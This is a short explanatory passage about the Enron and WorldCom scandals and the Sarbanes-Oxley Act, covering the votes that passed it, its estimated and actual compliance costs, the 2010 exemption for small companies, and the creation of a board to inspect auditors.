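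Accounting is a cautionary example of rules that follow a scandal. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Clients left its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and the firm of about 85,000 people soon fell apart. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within eight months of Enron's collapse, after a second huge fraud at the telecommunications company WorldCom. The vote was 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. Among other things, the law made companies assess their financial controls and have an auditor check them.

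The Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that the assessment would cost each company an average of $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. In a 2005 survey of 217 mostly large companies, the average first-year cost, including that fee, was $4.36 million. This was less than 0.1% of their average revenue, but the cost was much higher for smaller companies relative to their size, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest from the auditor's check. Enron's auditors had already been subject to detailed standards and a duty to be independent. The new law also created a public board to inspect auditors, who had largely policed themselves.
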